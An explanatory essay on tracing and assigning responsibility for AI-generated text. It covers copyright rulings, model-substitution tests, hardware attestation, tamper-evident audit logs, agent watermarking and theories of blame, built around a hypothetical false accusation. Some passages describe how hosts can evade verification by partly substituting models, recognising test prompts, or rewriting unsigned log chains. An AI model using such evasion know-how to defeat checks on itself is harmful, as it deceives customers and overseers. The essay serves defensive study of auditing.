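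GEMA therefore did not have to search the training set. However, Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* indicates that the court also treated the lyrics as part of the training data. The case may not show what would happen if a company denied ever using a text.

The court decided that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. It dismissed GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics. The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

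In July 2026, the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again found memorisation and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which keeps a recognisable work in compressed form. The Freelance notes that this contradicts a British ruling in a case that the picture agency Getty brought against Stability AI.

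Reyes could not easily use GEMA's method, because GEMA already had the lyrics and knew who wrote them. She has only a sentence of about a dozen tokens and no original to compare it with. If the model repeated the accusation in every test, this would suggest that it had learned the story from its training data, but would not identify the source. If its answers varied, the model probably made up the conviction.

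### What the EU's training-data summaries disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. According to Creative Commons, providers must describe their main sources, including large public datasets, licensed data, and data they collected from websites. A summary may name only the large datasets individually, and a provider can withhold some details if it can justify treating them as trade secrets.

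A songwriter could learn from such a summary that a provider had collected text from the web, but probably not whether it had collected her lyrics. Reyes couldn't use it to look for an article about a contractor with her name. The summary also describes a model's training data as a whole, so it can't show what led to a particular answer.

Most people could not use a printed list of several billion documents, but they could use a searchable index, and OLMoTrace shows that an organisation can build one. Providers have commercial and legal reasons not to. Privacy is another reason, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes any personal information in the training data easier to find. As a compromise, providers could let people search only for their own name or work, though they would then have to verify each person's identity.

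Regulators are starting to set requirements for the answers models give, as well as for the models themselves. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately, and to explain its methods to users.

### Who wants credit, and for what?

People want different things from attribution. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes creators, publishers, platforms such as Reddit, AI companies, and the readers who use their services. A novelist who mainly wants to be paid might be satisfied with a blanket licence, which requires no record of which book influenced which answer. A scientist building a reputation needs her name on the particular finding. A reader wants to check a claim or avoid accidental plagiarism.

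One group's interests can conflict with another's, and a group can also have conflicting interests of its own. Creators and the companies that distribute their work each want a larger share of the money. Some writers who object to unpaid training on their books use AI-generated art themselves.

Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single attribution system could satisfy everyone. In their framework, the groups concerned negotiate what attribution should achieve for a particular use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing, and how a system should provide it. Developers then build the system, and the groups test whether it meets their goals. Starting with these goals is better than starting with a technique, because an influence score would be of little use to a reader checking a date, and a web link would hardly help a songwriter whose lyrics are in the training data.

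Negotiation is the weak point, because creators need to know whether a company used their work before they can bargain, and commercial providers don't disclose this. Wührl and colleagues also describe large platforms that refused to negotiate even when legislation called for it. Collective organisations such as GEMA have more power than individual writers, but GEMA says it has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024 and that OpenAI showed no willingness to take it. GEMA went to court instead, so negotiations may depend on whether creators can credibly threaten to sue.

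A licensing deal doesn't guarantee a publisher accurate citations either, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*. The search tools it tested sometimes cited copied versions of articles.

### Correct sources for false or unlawful answers

Suppose the model had cited a real news report that said a court convicted Reyes. The citation would be accurate, but the statement would be false if the reporter had confused two contractors. The automated judge that Onweller and colleagues used would pass the statement, because it compared each claim with the cited page and not with court records. A correct report can also go out of date, for example if an appeal court later overturns a conviction.

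Citations can make such errors harder to notice, because readers may take a link as a sign that somebody has checked the claim. An editor who saw the link might not look up the judgment.

Crediting a source doesn't give a company permission to use it. If ChatGPT had printed Grönemeyer's name above the lyrics of "Männer", OpenAI would still have had no licence. Bridgman and Owen found that models with web search covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. The models could usually find the same story elsewhere for free, but some answers cited the paywalled page directly. Such a link correctly identifies the publisher, but whether the AI company was entitled to copy the article depends on copyright law and any contract between the company and the publisher.

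## What records show which system answered, and how it was set up?

Retrieved web pages are one of several things that can shape an answer without appearing in it. A company can also replace the model behind a product, change a safety filter, connect a new search tool or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Who is responsible for a wrong answer can depend on which of these changed. The news company contributed to the error if it used the system prompt to instruct the model to include any legal trouble, and the provider contributed if it had switched to a smaller model that morning to save money.

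*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a model service into five layers: the model itself, the software that runs it, the interface that accepts requests and bills for them, the application that assembles the prompt, and the use of the output. When a company builds its own tool on a public programming interface, the provider controls the first three layers and the company controls the fourth. If the news company had built the editor's writing tool this way, an investigator would need records from both the news company and the provider to reconstruct the answer.

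| What the investigator needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Provider |
| The software and numerical precision used to run it | Provider |
| The system prompt | News company, plus the provider if it adds instructions of its own |
| The temperature and other sampling settings | News company for the settings it chose, provider for the defaults |
| The editor's prompt | News company, and the provider if it keeps logs |
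| The retrieved web pages, as they read that day | Whichever company ran the search |
| The active filters and tools | Each company for its own |
| The answer before anyone edited it | News company, and the provider if it keeps logs |
| The edits and the decision to publish | News company |

If the editor had used the provider's own chat app, the provider would hold almost everything except the last item.

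Even with all these records, the investigator might not get the same sentence again, because the software draws words at random. But she could run the same set-up 1,000 times and count how often it accused Reyes of a crime. 300 accusations would reflect much worse on whoever configured the system than one would. She would need the old model to do this, though, and La Malfa and colleagues point out that once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can evaluate it.

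### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

The first item on the list is the model's version, which a customer usually knows only from what the seller reports. Many companies host models that someone else developed, and a host can save money by substituting a cheaper model without telling customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical question. Their test needs two piles of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a reference copy of the model that the tester trusts. It compares pairs of answers position by position and counts how often they have the same token. If *A* is the average number of matches, the distance between the piles is

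*A*(reference, reference) + *A*(service, service) − 2*A*(reference, service)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 18, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 11. The distance is 12 + 18 − (2 × 11) = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To check whether 8 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 8.

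In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The altered models included compressed ones, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory, and ones with the green-list watermark, so a host could fail the test just by watermarking its text.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one host) for four of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download. Each test cost less than a dollar. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published models. At the test's 1% error rate, we would expect fewer than one such result by chance. One host's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A host might have compressed the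 model or made a mistake in its software, so a difference doesn't prove dishonesty.

A dishonest host can make the test much less useful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a host that sent only some requests to a compressed model. When it sent 20% of them there, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because whoever writes its system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

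### Honest variation and partial substitution

Honest hosts also use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, and often don't document them. A test that treats every difference as cheating will wrongly flag honest hosts, but tolerating all these differences may leave it unable to detect any cheating.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. Its premise is that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that look odd even after the tester has corrected for the shift. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates

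z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position *t* is under the model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of sₜ. The tester chooses the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero in total, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for that count comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

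TokenRhythm's method had a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9% in trials on 26 honest endpoints. When a host sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model, the method had at least a 69% chance of catching it in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and conditions. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test caught none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison, but TokenRhythm designed that comparison.

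The method did worst in the case most relevant to Reyes, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, running on the developer's own platform, and requests used default settings. At 10% substitution, the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. It did much better when another host served the same old release, so detection depended on how the model was served as well as which model it was. An inquiry into whether an older version answered the editor could easily run into the same problem.

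These tests also measure a service's average behavior, so they can't settle which model wrote a particular answer. If an audit proved that a host had sent 10% of its requests to other models, there would still be a 90% chance, without further evidence, that the advertised model wrote the sentence about Reyes.

### What can a customer compare a closed model with?

All these tests need a reference copy, which the provider of a closed model doesn't release. A tester can still check a reseller by comparing it with the provider's official service.

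Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and examined three closely, testing eight models at each. They used a fingerprinting program to put a set of questions to each model and match its answers to those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a model other than the one advertised. In a separate test where they knew which model was running, the program identified it correctly 96% of the time.

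Some of the fingerprints did not fit the accuracy scores. At two resellers, the fingerprint of "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, but its score on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. A model that small would probably do much worse, so the fingerprint may have been wrong or the reseller may have sent different questions to different models. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but were only about 37% accurate on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning to save money. If the news company had bought its access from such a reseller, the provider's model might have written the profile under settings that the provider never chose.

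Using the official service as the reference leaves the provider unchecked. As Zhou and colleagues note, a customer can compare a closed model's answers only with its earlier ones. The news company could send the same 25 prompts every month and save the results, which would cost very little. If the answers changed between March and April, the company would know that something was different, but not whether it was the model, the system prompt or a sampling setting. Reyes's lawyer couldn't make this comparison, because she would have no answers from before the dispute.

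### Signed statements from secure hardware

Hardware could provide the missing evidence. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects the software and data inside it, even from the company that operates the machine. In a process called attestation, the hardware can calculate a hash of the software and model it has loaded and sign the result. A customer then compares the signed hash with one the provider has published. The hash doesn't reveal the model's parameters, so a provider could publish it and still keep the model closed. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but they would no longer have to rely on the provider's claim about which model was running.

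The slowdown seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start answering. With one request at a time, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. Zhou and colleagues cite another study that found an overhead below 7% for most requests, approaching zero for larger models. Purely mathematical proofs of a model's calculations are much slower. One system that Zhou and colleagues reviewed can take up to 15 minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

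Attestation would help with the profile of Reyes only if the protected system signed each answer, or at least a log entry for it. Otherwise the provider could show that the approved model was running somewhere, but not that it answered the editor. Someone would also have to connect the hash to a version that outsiders had tested, since a hash alone doesn't show how often a model invents convictions. The news company would have to keep separate records of its system prompt and retrieved pages, because it assembles them outside the provider's hardware.

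Customers can't enable attestation themselves. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider and found that all ten need the provider's cooperation. They also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request.

### An audit trail for the whole system

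Attestation covers what ran on one company's machines, but investigators also need to know who decided to run it and why. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose keeping both kinds of information in one chronological record. They argue that organisations now have this information scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

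One of their hypothetical cases is a bank whose mortgage chatbot recommends an unsuitable product. The bank had fine-tuned a closed model on its own customer-service transcripts, and a risk committee had approved both the model and the data. To investigate the complaint, the bank needs to know which version was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings it used, which customers could reach it, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In a second case, a hospital uses a model to draft visit notes, and some patients receive follow-up care late. The hospital also needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unedited. A similar record of editing would be useful at the news company, where the editor only skimmed the profile.

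Software would record the technical events automatically, such as the start of a training run, a test result, a new release, a changed system prompt or a triggered filter. People would enter three kinds of decision:

- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a version.
- A waiver allows an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that the tests are complete. (It is unrelated to the hardware signature of the same name.)

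The record of each decision includes its owner, the reasons, any conditions and the versions it covers. Suppose the news company approved its writing tool on condition that an editor check every fact, and a manager then waived the check for short profiles until the end of the month. That waiver could matter more than the model's version number to a court judging whether the company was careless.

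To make later changes visible, the software links the entries in a chain. If eᵢ is the content of entry *i*, its hash is

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 41. An auditor can recompute the chain from the start and find the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole file can tamper with a plain chain. They can change entry 40 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last ten entries, because the shorter chain is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. Registration would solve both problems if the service kept a recent hash that the company couldn't alter.

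Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the idea works. It records events from a common training program and a web service, collects people's decisions through a text interface, and checks the chain, which has no signatures. They say it adds little overhead but give no measurements, and they describe no trial in a working organisation, so its practicality is largely untested.

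The library can also store a hash of each request and answer instead of the full text, with an optional short preview. This protects users' privacy, but if the editor changed one comma in the profile, the published version would no longer match the stored hash.

For a dispute between two companies, the proposal lets each keep its detailed log private and publish a signed reference to particular entries, with a few facts such as the model's version. The news company could store the provider's reference beside its own record of the request. The provider would have to agree to this, and Reyes would still have to go through a court or regulator to obtain the entries themselves.

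### Can a tamper-evident record still be false?

A chain protects entries only after somebody has written them. Ojewale and colleagues write that a successful check shows the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". If the provider never recorded that it had switched models on the morning of the editor's request, the log would be misleading even though every hash was correct. An engineer could also enter the wrong version by mistake, or a manager could attest to tests that nobody ran.

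This is a serious objection, because the companies that decide what to log are the ones an inquiry may blame. But a chained log still makes deception harder if an outsider holds its hashes. The provider couldn't quietly rewrite the log later, so it would have to leave out the switch when it happened, before it knew that Reyes would complain. A court could also question the named owner of a false attestation.

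Separate records can expose some omissions. If the news company's log shows a request at 10:14 and the provider's log shows none, one of them is wrong. Hardware attestation could reduce false entries about the model, because the version would come from a signed measurement instead of an employee. Neither helps much with decisions made in conversation or failed tests run outside the logging system. An auditor would have to interview staff and read their emails to find those.

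Even a truthful and complete log doesn't establish what caused the error. It could show that the provider changed the model on Monday and that the false profile appeared on Tuesday, but the old model might have made the same mistake. An investigator would have to run both versions to find out.

### Tracing several agents from the final text

Some systems divide a task among several agents, which are programs that each use a language model to do one part. One agent might research Reyes, another draft the profile and a third edit it, and different companies might run them. If nobody kept the messages between the agents, the published text may be the only evidence left.

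In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent its own watermark key. An auditor with a list of the keys moves a window along the text and scores each stretch against every key. Where a different key starts to score highest, the auditor marks a boundary and assigns the next segment to that key's agent.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. General-purpose language models got at most 32% right without watermarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key, since the green-list watermark reached 79–83% when used that way.

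Finding the agent that made the mistake was much harder. Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked a language model which agent was at fault. The model was right at most 4% of the time without watermarks, and 22–24% of the time with names recovered from the watermarks. Even with the original names, it was right only about a third to a half of the time, so knowing who wrote each part is evidently not enough to identify the agent at fault reliably.

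The method also depends on every agent adding its watermark honestly and on a trusted auditor holding the keys. Nian and colleagues did not study forged or deliberately suppressed watermarks.

The experiments used conversations in which each agent's words remained in the text. In a finished article they may not, because the last agent can rewrite everything that came before. Suppose the research agent confused Reyes with another contractor and included the accusation in its notes, which the drafting agent then turned into a profile. The profile would carry the drafting agent's watermark, and only a saved copy of the notes would show where the mistake began.

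## Why does knowing a text's origin not settle who is responsible for it?

Suppose every tracing method worked perfectly. The record would show that at 10:14 a known version of the provider's model wrote the sentence about Reyes, in a profile that a named editor had requested. The editor had asked only for the facts. The system looked up no web pages, nothing in the training data mentioned a conviction, and the model made the conviction up. The editor had the draft open for 40 seconds and published it unchanged.

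Nobody could then dispute where the sentence came from, but the provider, the news company and the editor could still blame one another. Getting from the record to someone who must answer for the sentence takes three steps:

1. Provenance supports a claim about cause. It shows which people and systems contributed to the sentence.
2. Responsibility also depends on what those people knew or should have known, what they could have prevented, and what they had a duty to do.
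3. Accountability needs a forum that can demand an explanation from them and impose consequences.

### From cause to fault

Causation alone doesn't identify who is responsible, because several parties caused the sentence to appear. It would not have appeared if the provider had not released the model, the company had not bought access, or the editor had not clicked "publish". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame as causation plus fault. Even a perfect record of the sentence's origin establishes only causation, not fault.

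The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most theories of moral responsibility share. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to foresee the possible consequences, and been free to act differently.

What people should foresee changes with experience. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he expected. When worms were new, it was unclear whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. Similarly, an editor might have been surprised in 2022 that a chatbot could invent a criminal conviction, but should know this in 2026.

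| Party | What the perfect record settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its model invented the conviction | Whether it could reasonably have prevented such errors, and whether it warned customers clearly enough |
| News company (deployer) | It supplied the tool and published the profile | Whether it gave its editors enough time and instruction to check facts |
| Editor (user) | The editor requested the profile and approved it after 40 seconds | Whether the editor was careless or followed the newsroom's normal practice |

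A fuller record could help fill in the last column. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) presents traceability as the way to put accountability into practice and defines it broadly enough to include how and why people created a system. With such a record, the forum could read the provider's test results and the newsroom's schedules.

Suppose a provider's documents showed that it had rejected a filter that would have halved the number of invented convictions, because the filter also blocked many true ones. Someone would still have to judge whether that decision was reasonable, and people who agreed on every fact could disagree about it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering. The official definitions of traceability already touch on justification, since one of them concerns whether each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing",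 but a traced record does not show whether the reason is good enough.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Perfect provenance would mainly help with many hands, which Bovens also describes. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, consider tracing harm through a machine-learning system hard but technically achievable.

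Developers present "bugs" as an unavoidable part of software. This excuse sounds more plausible for machine learning, because statistical systems always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose makers could dismiss any missed tumour as one of the expected errors. The provider could say the same about the invented conviction. But people chose to release each system at its error rate, and an error that was once unavoidable can become negligent when better tools exist. To decide whether the invented conviction was unavoidable or negligent, a forum would need to know what other providers had achieved, which isn't part of the sentence's history.

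A perfect trace might encourage people to use the computer as a scapegoat, because "the model wrote it" would be a proven fact. Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet was part of the cause but had no intentions. Yet some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, did blame the model itself. Others blamed the user, and many held the companies and developers responsible.

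Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) observes that providers' terms of service make users responsible for the output. If a model systematically defamed a public figure, its users would be liable, which the paper calls absurd. This objection is convincing when users only read the answers in a private chat, but less so when a news company publishes them. Reyes never agreed to the terms, so while they might affect how the provider and the news company split the cost, they are no reason to deny her a claim against the provider.

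### When nobody could have predicted the sentence

The provider's more serious defence is that it could not have known its model would accuse Reyes. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines make this defence valid.

With an ordinary machine, we blame the operator if it worked as specified and the manufacturer if it did not. We blame a person who burns down a house with a candle, but we blame the candle's maker if it explodes. Operators have control because they know what to expect from the operating manual, even if it is unwritten. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The operator didn't choose this behaviour and the manufacturer couldn't predict it, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility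 gap.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) finds the same gap in language models. Nobody can easily explain why a model produced a particular token, and everyone involved can blame the system's complexity, a pattern the paper calls "mutual deflection". Perfect provenance wouldn't prevent this, because it would identify the model but not explain why it wrote "fraud".

The gap seems narrower for Reyes than for the executive. The elevator keeps learning while people use it, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it answers. The provider can therefore test the same version thousands of times before release. The provider couldn't have predicted the sentence about Reyes, but it could have estimated how often the model invents convictions. If this happened in one profile in 10,000, a million profiles would falsely accuse about 100 people. Each newsroom would probably see at most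 one of these mistakes, but the provider could know the rate.

Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it does not guarantee against individual errors. That seems too strict. We blame drunk drivers even though they can't predict whom they will hit, because they know enough to decide not to drive. A provider that knows its model's error rate likewise knows enough to decide whether to release it, restrict it or warn customers. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

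The editor could also have checked the profile before it did any harm. Matthias anticipated this reply, writing that if every machine had a human expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Percy and d'Avila Garcez likewise think that thorough human checks largely undo the productivity gains from AI. This may overstate the problem, since looking up one conviction takes less time than researching and writing a profile. But the time that checking takes explains why a company that bought the tool to work faster might let the checks become a formality.

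A gap in blame also needn't leave Reyes to bear the loss. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a party can be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour for harms with many contributors, whoever is best placed to prevent a type of harm pays for it without proof of fault. Matthias stressed power more than prediction in an interview with The Irish Times (2023). He said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

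### The person nearest the mistake

If the provider successfully argues that nobody could have foreseen the sentence, the blame may fall on the editor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people take the blame for automated systems they barely control. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

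One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the accident was primarily due to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring clog in the pipes and that maintenance workers had been told to cut corners.

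A perfect log of the control room would have correctly identified the operators, but it would also have encouraged people to blame them too much. The record of the profile has the same weakness. It contains the editor's name and the 40 seconds, but a decision by the provider to spend less on testing might appear only as a version number.

Safety rules can make this worse. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot met this standard when Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, so under that standard only the pilots could have failed. A provider's warning that users should check important facts has a similar effect, because the model still counts as performing as described when its output includes an invented conviction, and only the editor can be at fault.

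The pilots had to act in an emergency, whereas a profile of a builder can usually wait until tomorrow. But if the company expected 60 profiles in an eight-hour day, the editor would have eight minutes to write and check each one, and most of the blame should go to whoever set the target. If the editor had a free afternoon and still spent only 40 seconds, they deserve much more of the blame.

Good records can also protect the person nearest the mistake. Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. She suggests this was partly because the cases became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. If investigators could quickly obtain records of the managers' and the provider's decisions, the editor would be less likely to seem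 the obvious culprit.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers distinguish several senses of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the distinction between attributability and accountability to Gary Watson. Conduct is attributable to a person when it reflects that person's values. Holding the person accountable also involves demanding certain behaviour and responding adversely when we don't get it, which raises questions of fairness. David Shoemaker added answerability, which concerns the person's judgements about what there was reason to do.

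Attributability, in Watson's sense, is different from the attribution that a watermark supports. A detector can link the accusation to the model, but the accusation isn't attributable to the editor, because the editor had no view about whether Reyes was a criminal. The decision to publish after 40 seconds probably is attributable to the editor, since it suggests little concern for whether the profile was true.

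The editor can also explain why they published the text without checking it, but nobody can give a reason for accusing her of fraud, because nobody decided to accuse her. An engineer could describe the probabilities that produced the word "fraud", but that would explain a mechanism, not a person's reason. It might still be unfair to blame the editor fully if the newsroom's targets left no time for checks.

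Some philosophers, called attributionists, hold that attributability is enough for blame, even when the person lacked control. If they are right, Matthias's gap shrinks, because a provider that knew its model made up crimes and released it anyway would have shown how little it cared about people like Reyes, whether or not it could control each sentence. Critics reply that this reduces blame to a low opinion of somebody. A company also may not have attitudes the way a person does. Even for an attributionist, a log wouldn't be enough to assign blame, because an editor who was indifferent to the truth and one who was exhausted could leave identical records.

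All these theories concern whether someone deserves blame. Bovens's distinction between actor and forum concerns who can make somebody answer, and Cooper and colleagues combine the two approaches. People whose faulty conduct contributed to a harm are candidates for the role of actor, and those who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. An organisation can also make somebody accountable who was not at fault, for example because that person can explain what happened or holds a senior position. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, similarly places affected people in the forum and describes accountability as a relation between actors, "not a property of the model".

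Provenance can't create that relation, so Reyes could hold a perfect record of the provider's part in the error and still get no answer.

### Is traceability necessary?

Traceability could still be necessary for accountability even if it isn't sufficient. Ojewale and colleagues count identifiable actors and traceable records among the requirements for accountability, and a forum can't question an anonymous blogger until it knows who the blogger is.

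But this shows only that a forum needs to find an actor. It doesn't need to know which model, if any, wrote the text. Reyes already knows who published the profile, so she can demand an explanation even if the news company has deleted every prompt.

Scientific publishing treats a text's origin and responsibility for it as separate questions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. It doesn't allow a chatbot to be an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work's accuracy. Authors may use a chatbot if they disclose it, but they remain responsible for what it wrote. If a paper contains an invented reference, the journal can ask the authors to explain it without finding out which model produced it.

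A lawyer who signs a court filing would have to answer for a made-up precedent in it, whether or not the text had a watermark. The law firm Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* says a watermark could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test". A court might treat one as a reason to ask whether the lawyer had followed a rule on disclosing AI use.

A signature identifies someone who has promised to answer for a text, but that person may have had no real chance to check it. A company could deliberately create a moral crumple zone by appointing one editor to sign 200 machine-written articles a day. The signature is worth more if the signer has the time to check each article and the authority to refuse it.

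Signatures also do little to hold the provider accountable. If 100 publishers each apologised for an article that invented a criminal conviction, people might not notice that the same model had written all 100. Somebody would have to trace the articles to the model to discover the pattern and press the provider to fix the problem. Tracing a text to the model is therefore almost necessary for judging the provider's part in it, but not for judging the publisher's.

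### Does marking shift the blame to users?

Waters (2026) reports in *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* that some users who objected to Anthropic's watermark were thinking of text that Claude had only edited, translated or formatted. Using AI can already damage a writer's reputation. CEPA cites the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who faced a backlash after saying she had asked a chatbot how to develop an idea beautifully. She later explained that she used AI only for research.

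Anthropic says that its watermark does not change who owns a text, "who is legally responsible for it", or what rights users have under the company's terms. The statement about legal responsibility is correct, and it applies to the provider as much as to the user, so neither can cite the watermark as proof that the other is to blame.

But the watermark can change whom people blame, even if the law stays the same. A school or employer that finds one will question the student or employee, and probably not the provider. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's alert, advises organisations to decide which AI-generated work employees may produce, "because there will now be a way to validate" whether they used AI. The alert also notes that the EU's Code requires providers to forbid users from removing the watermark. So a rule meant to make providers more transparent has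 given users a new duty, in the kind of contract that Percy and d'Avila Garcez say people rarely read.

Users deserve some of this scrutiny, because they choose what to ask for and what to do with the answer. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes someone who tells a model to "demonstrate" that a treatment works and then presents the result as an objective review of the evidence. That person is misleading readers, whatever the model's faults. But according to the paper, the model's design is also to blame if the model readily complies or fabricates references, and so is an institution that allows the result into important work unchecked. The paper stresses that sharing responsibility among several parties doesn't lessen it.

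A watermark can't distinguish that user from one who asked for a fair summary and received a false one, but a saved prompt can. The editor asked only for the facts about Reyes. That is a good defense against the charge of inventing the accusation, but not against the charge of publishing it unchecked.

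## How have courts and lawmakers assigned responsibility for AI-written text?

In several well-known disputes over false text, nobody denied that software had written it. Judges still had to decide whether the software's developer, the company that deployed it or the person who used it had failed in a duty, and they mostly applied rules much older than language models.

### The airline that deployed a chatbot

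In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto after their grandmother died. The site's chatbot wrote that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, if they applied within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and mostly won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

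To establish that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline owed that duty because Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

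The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but this did not help the airline because Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

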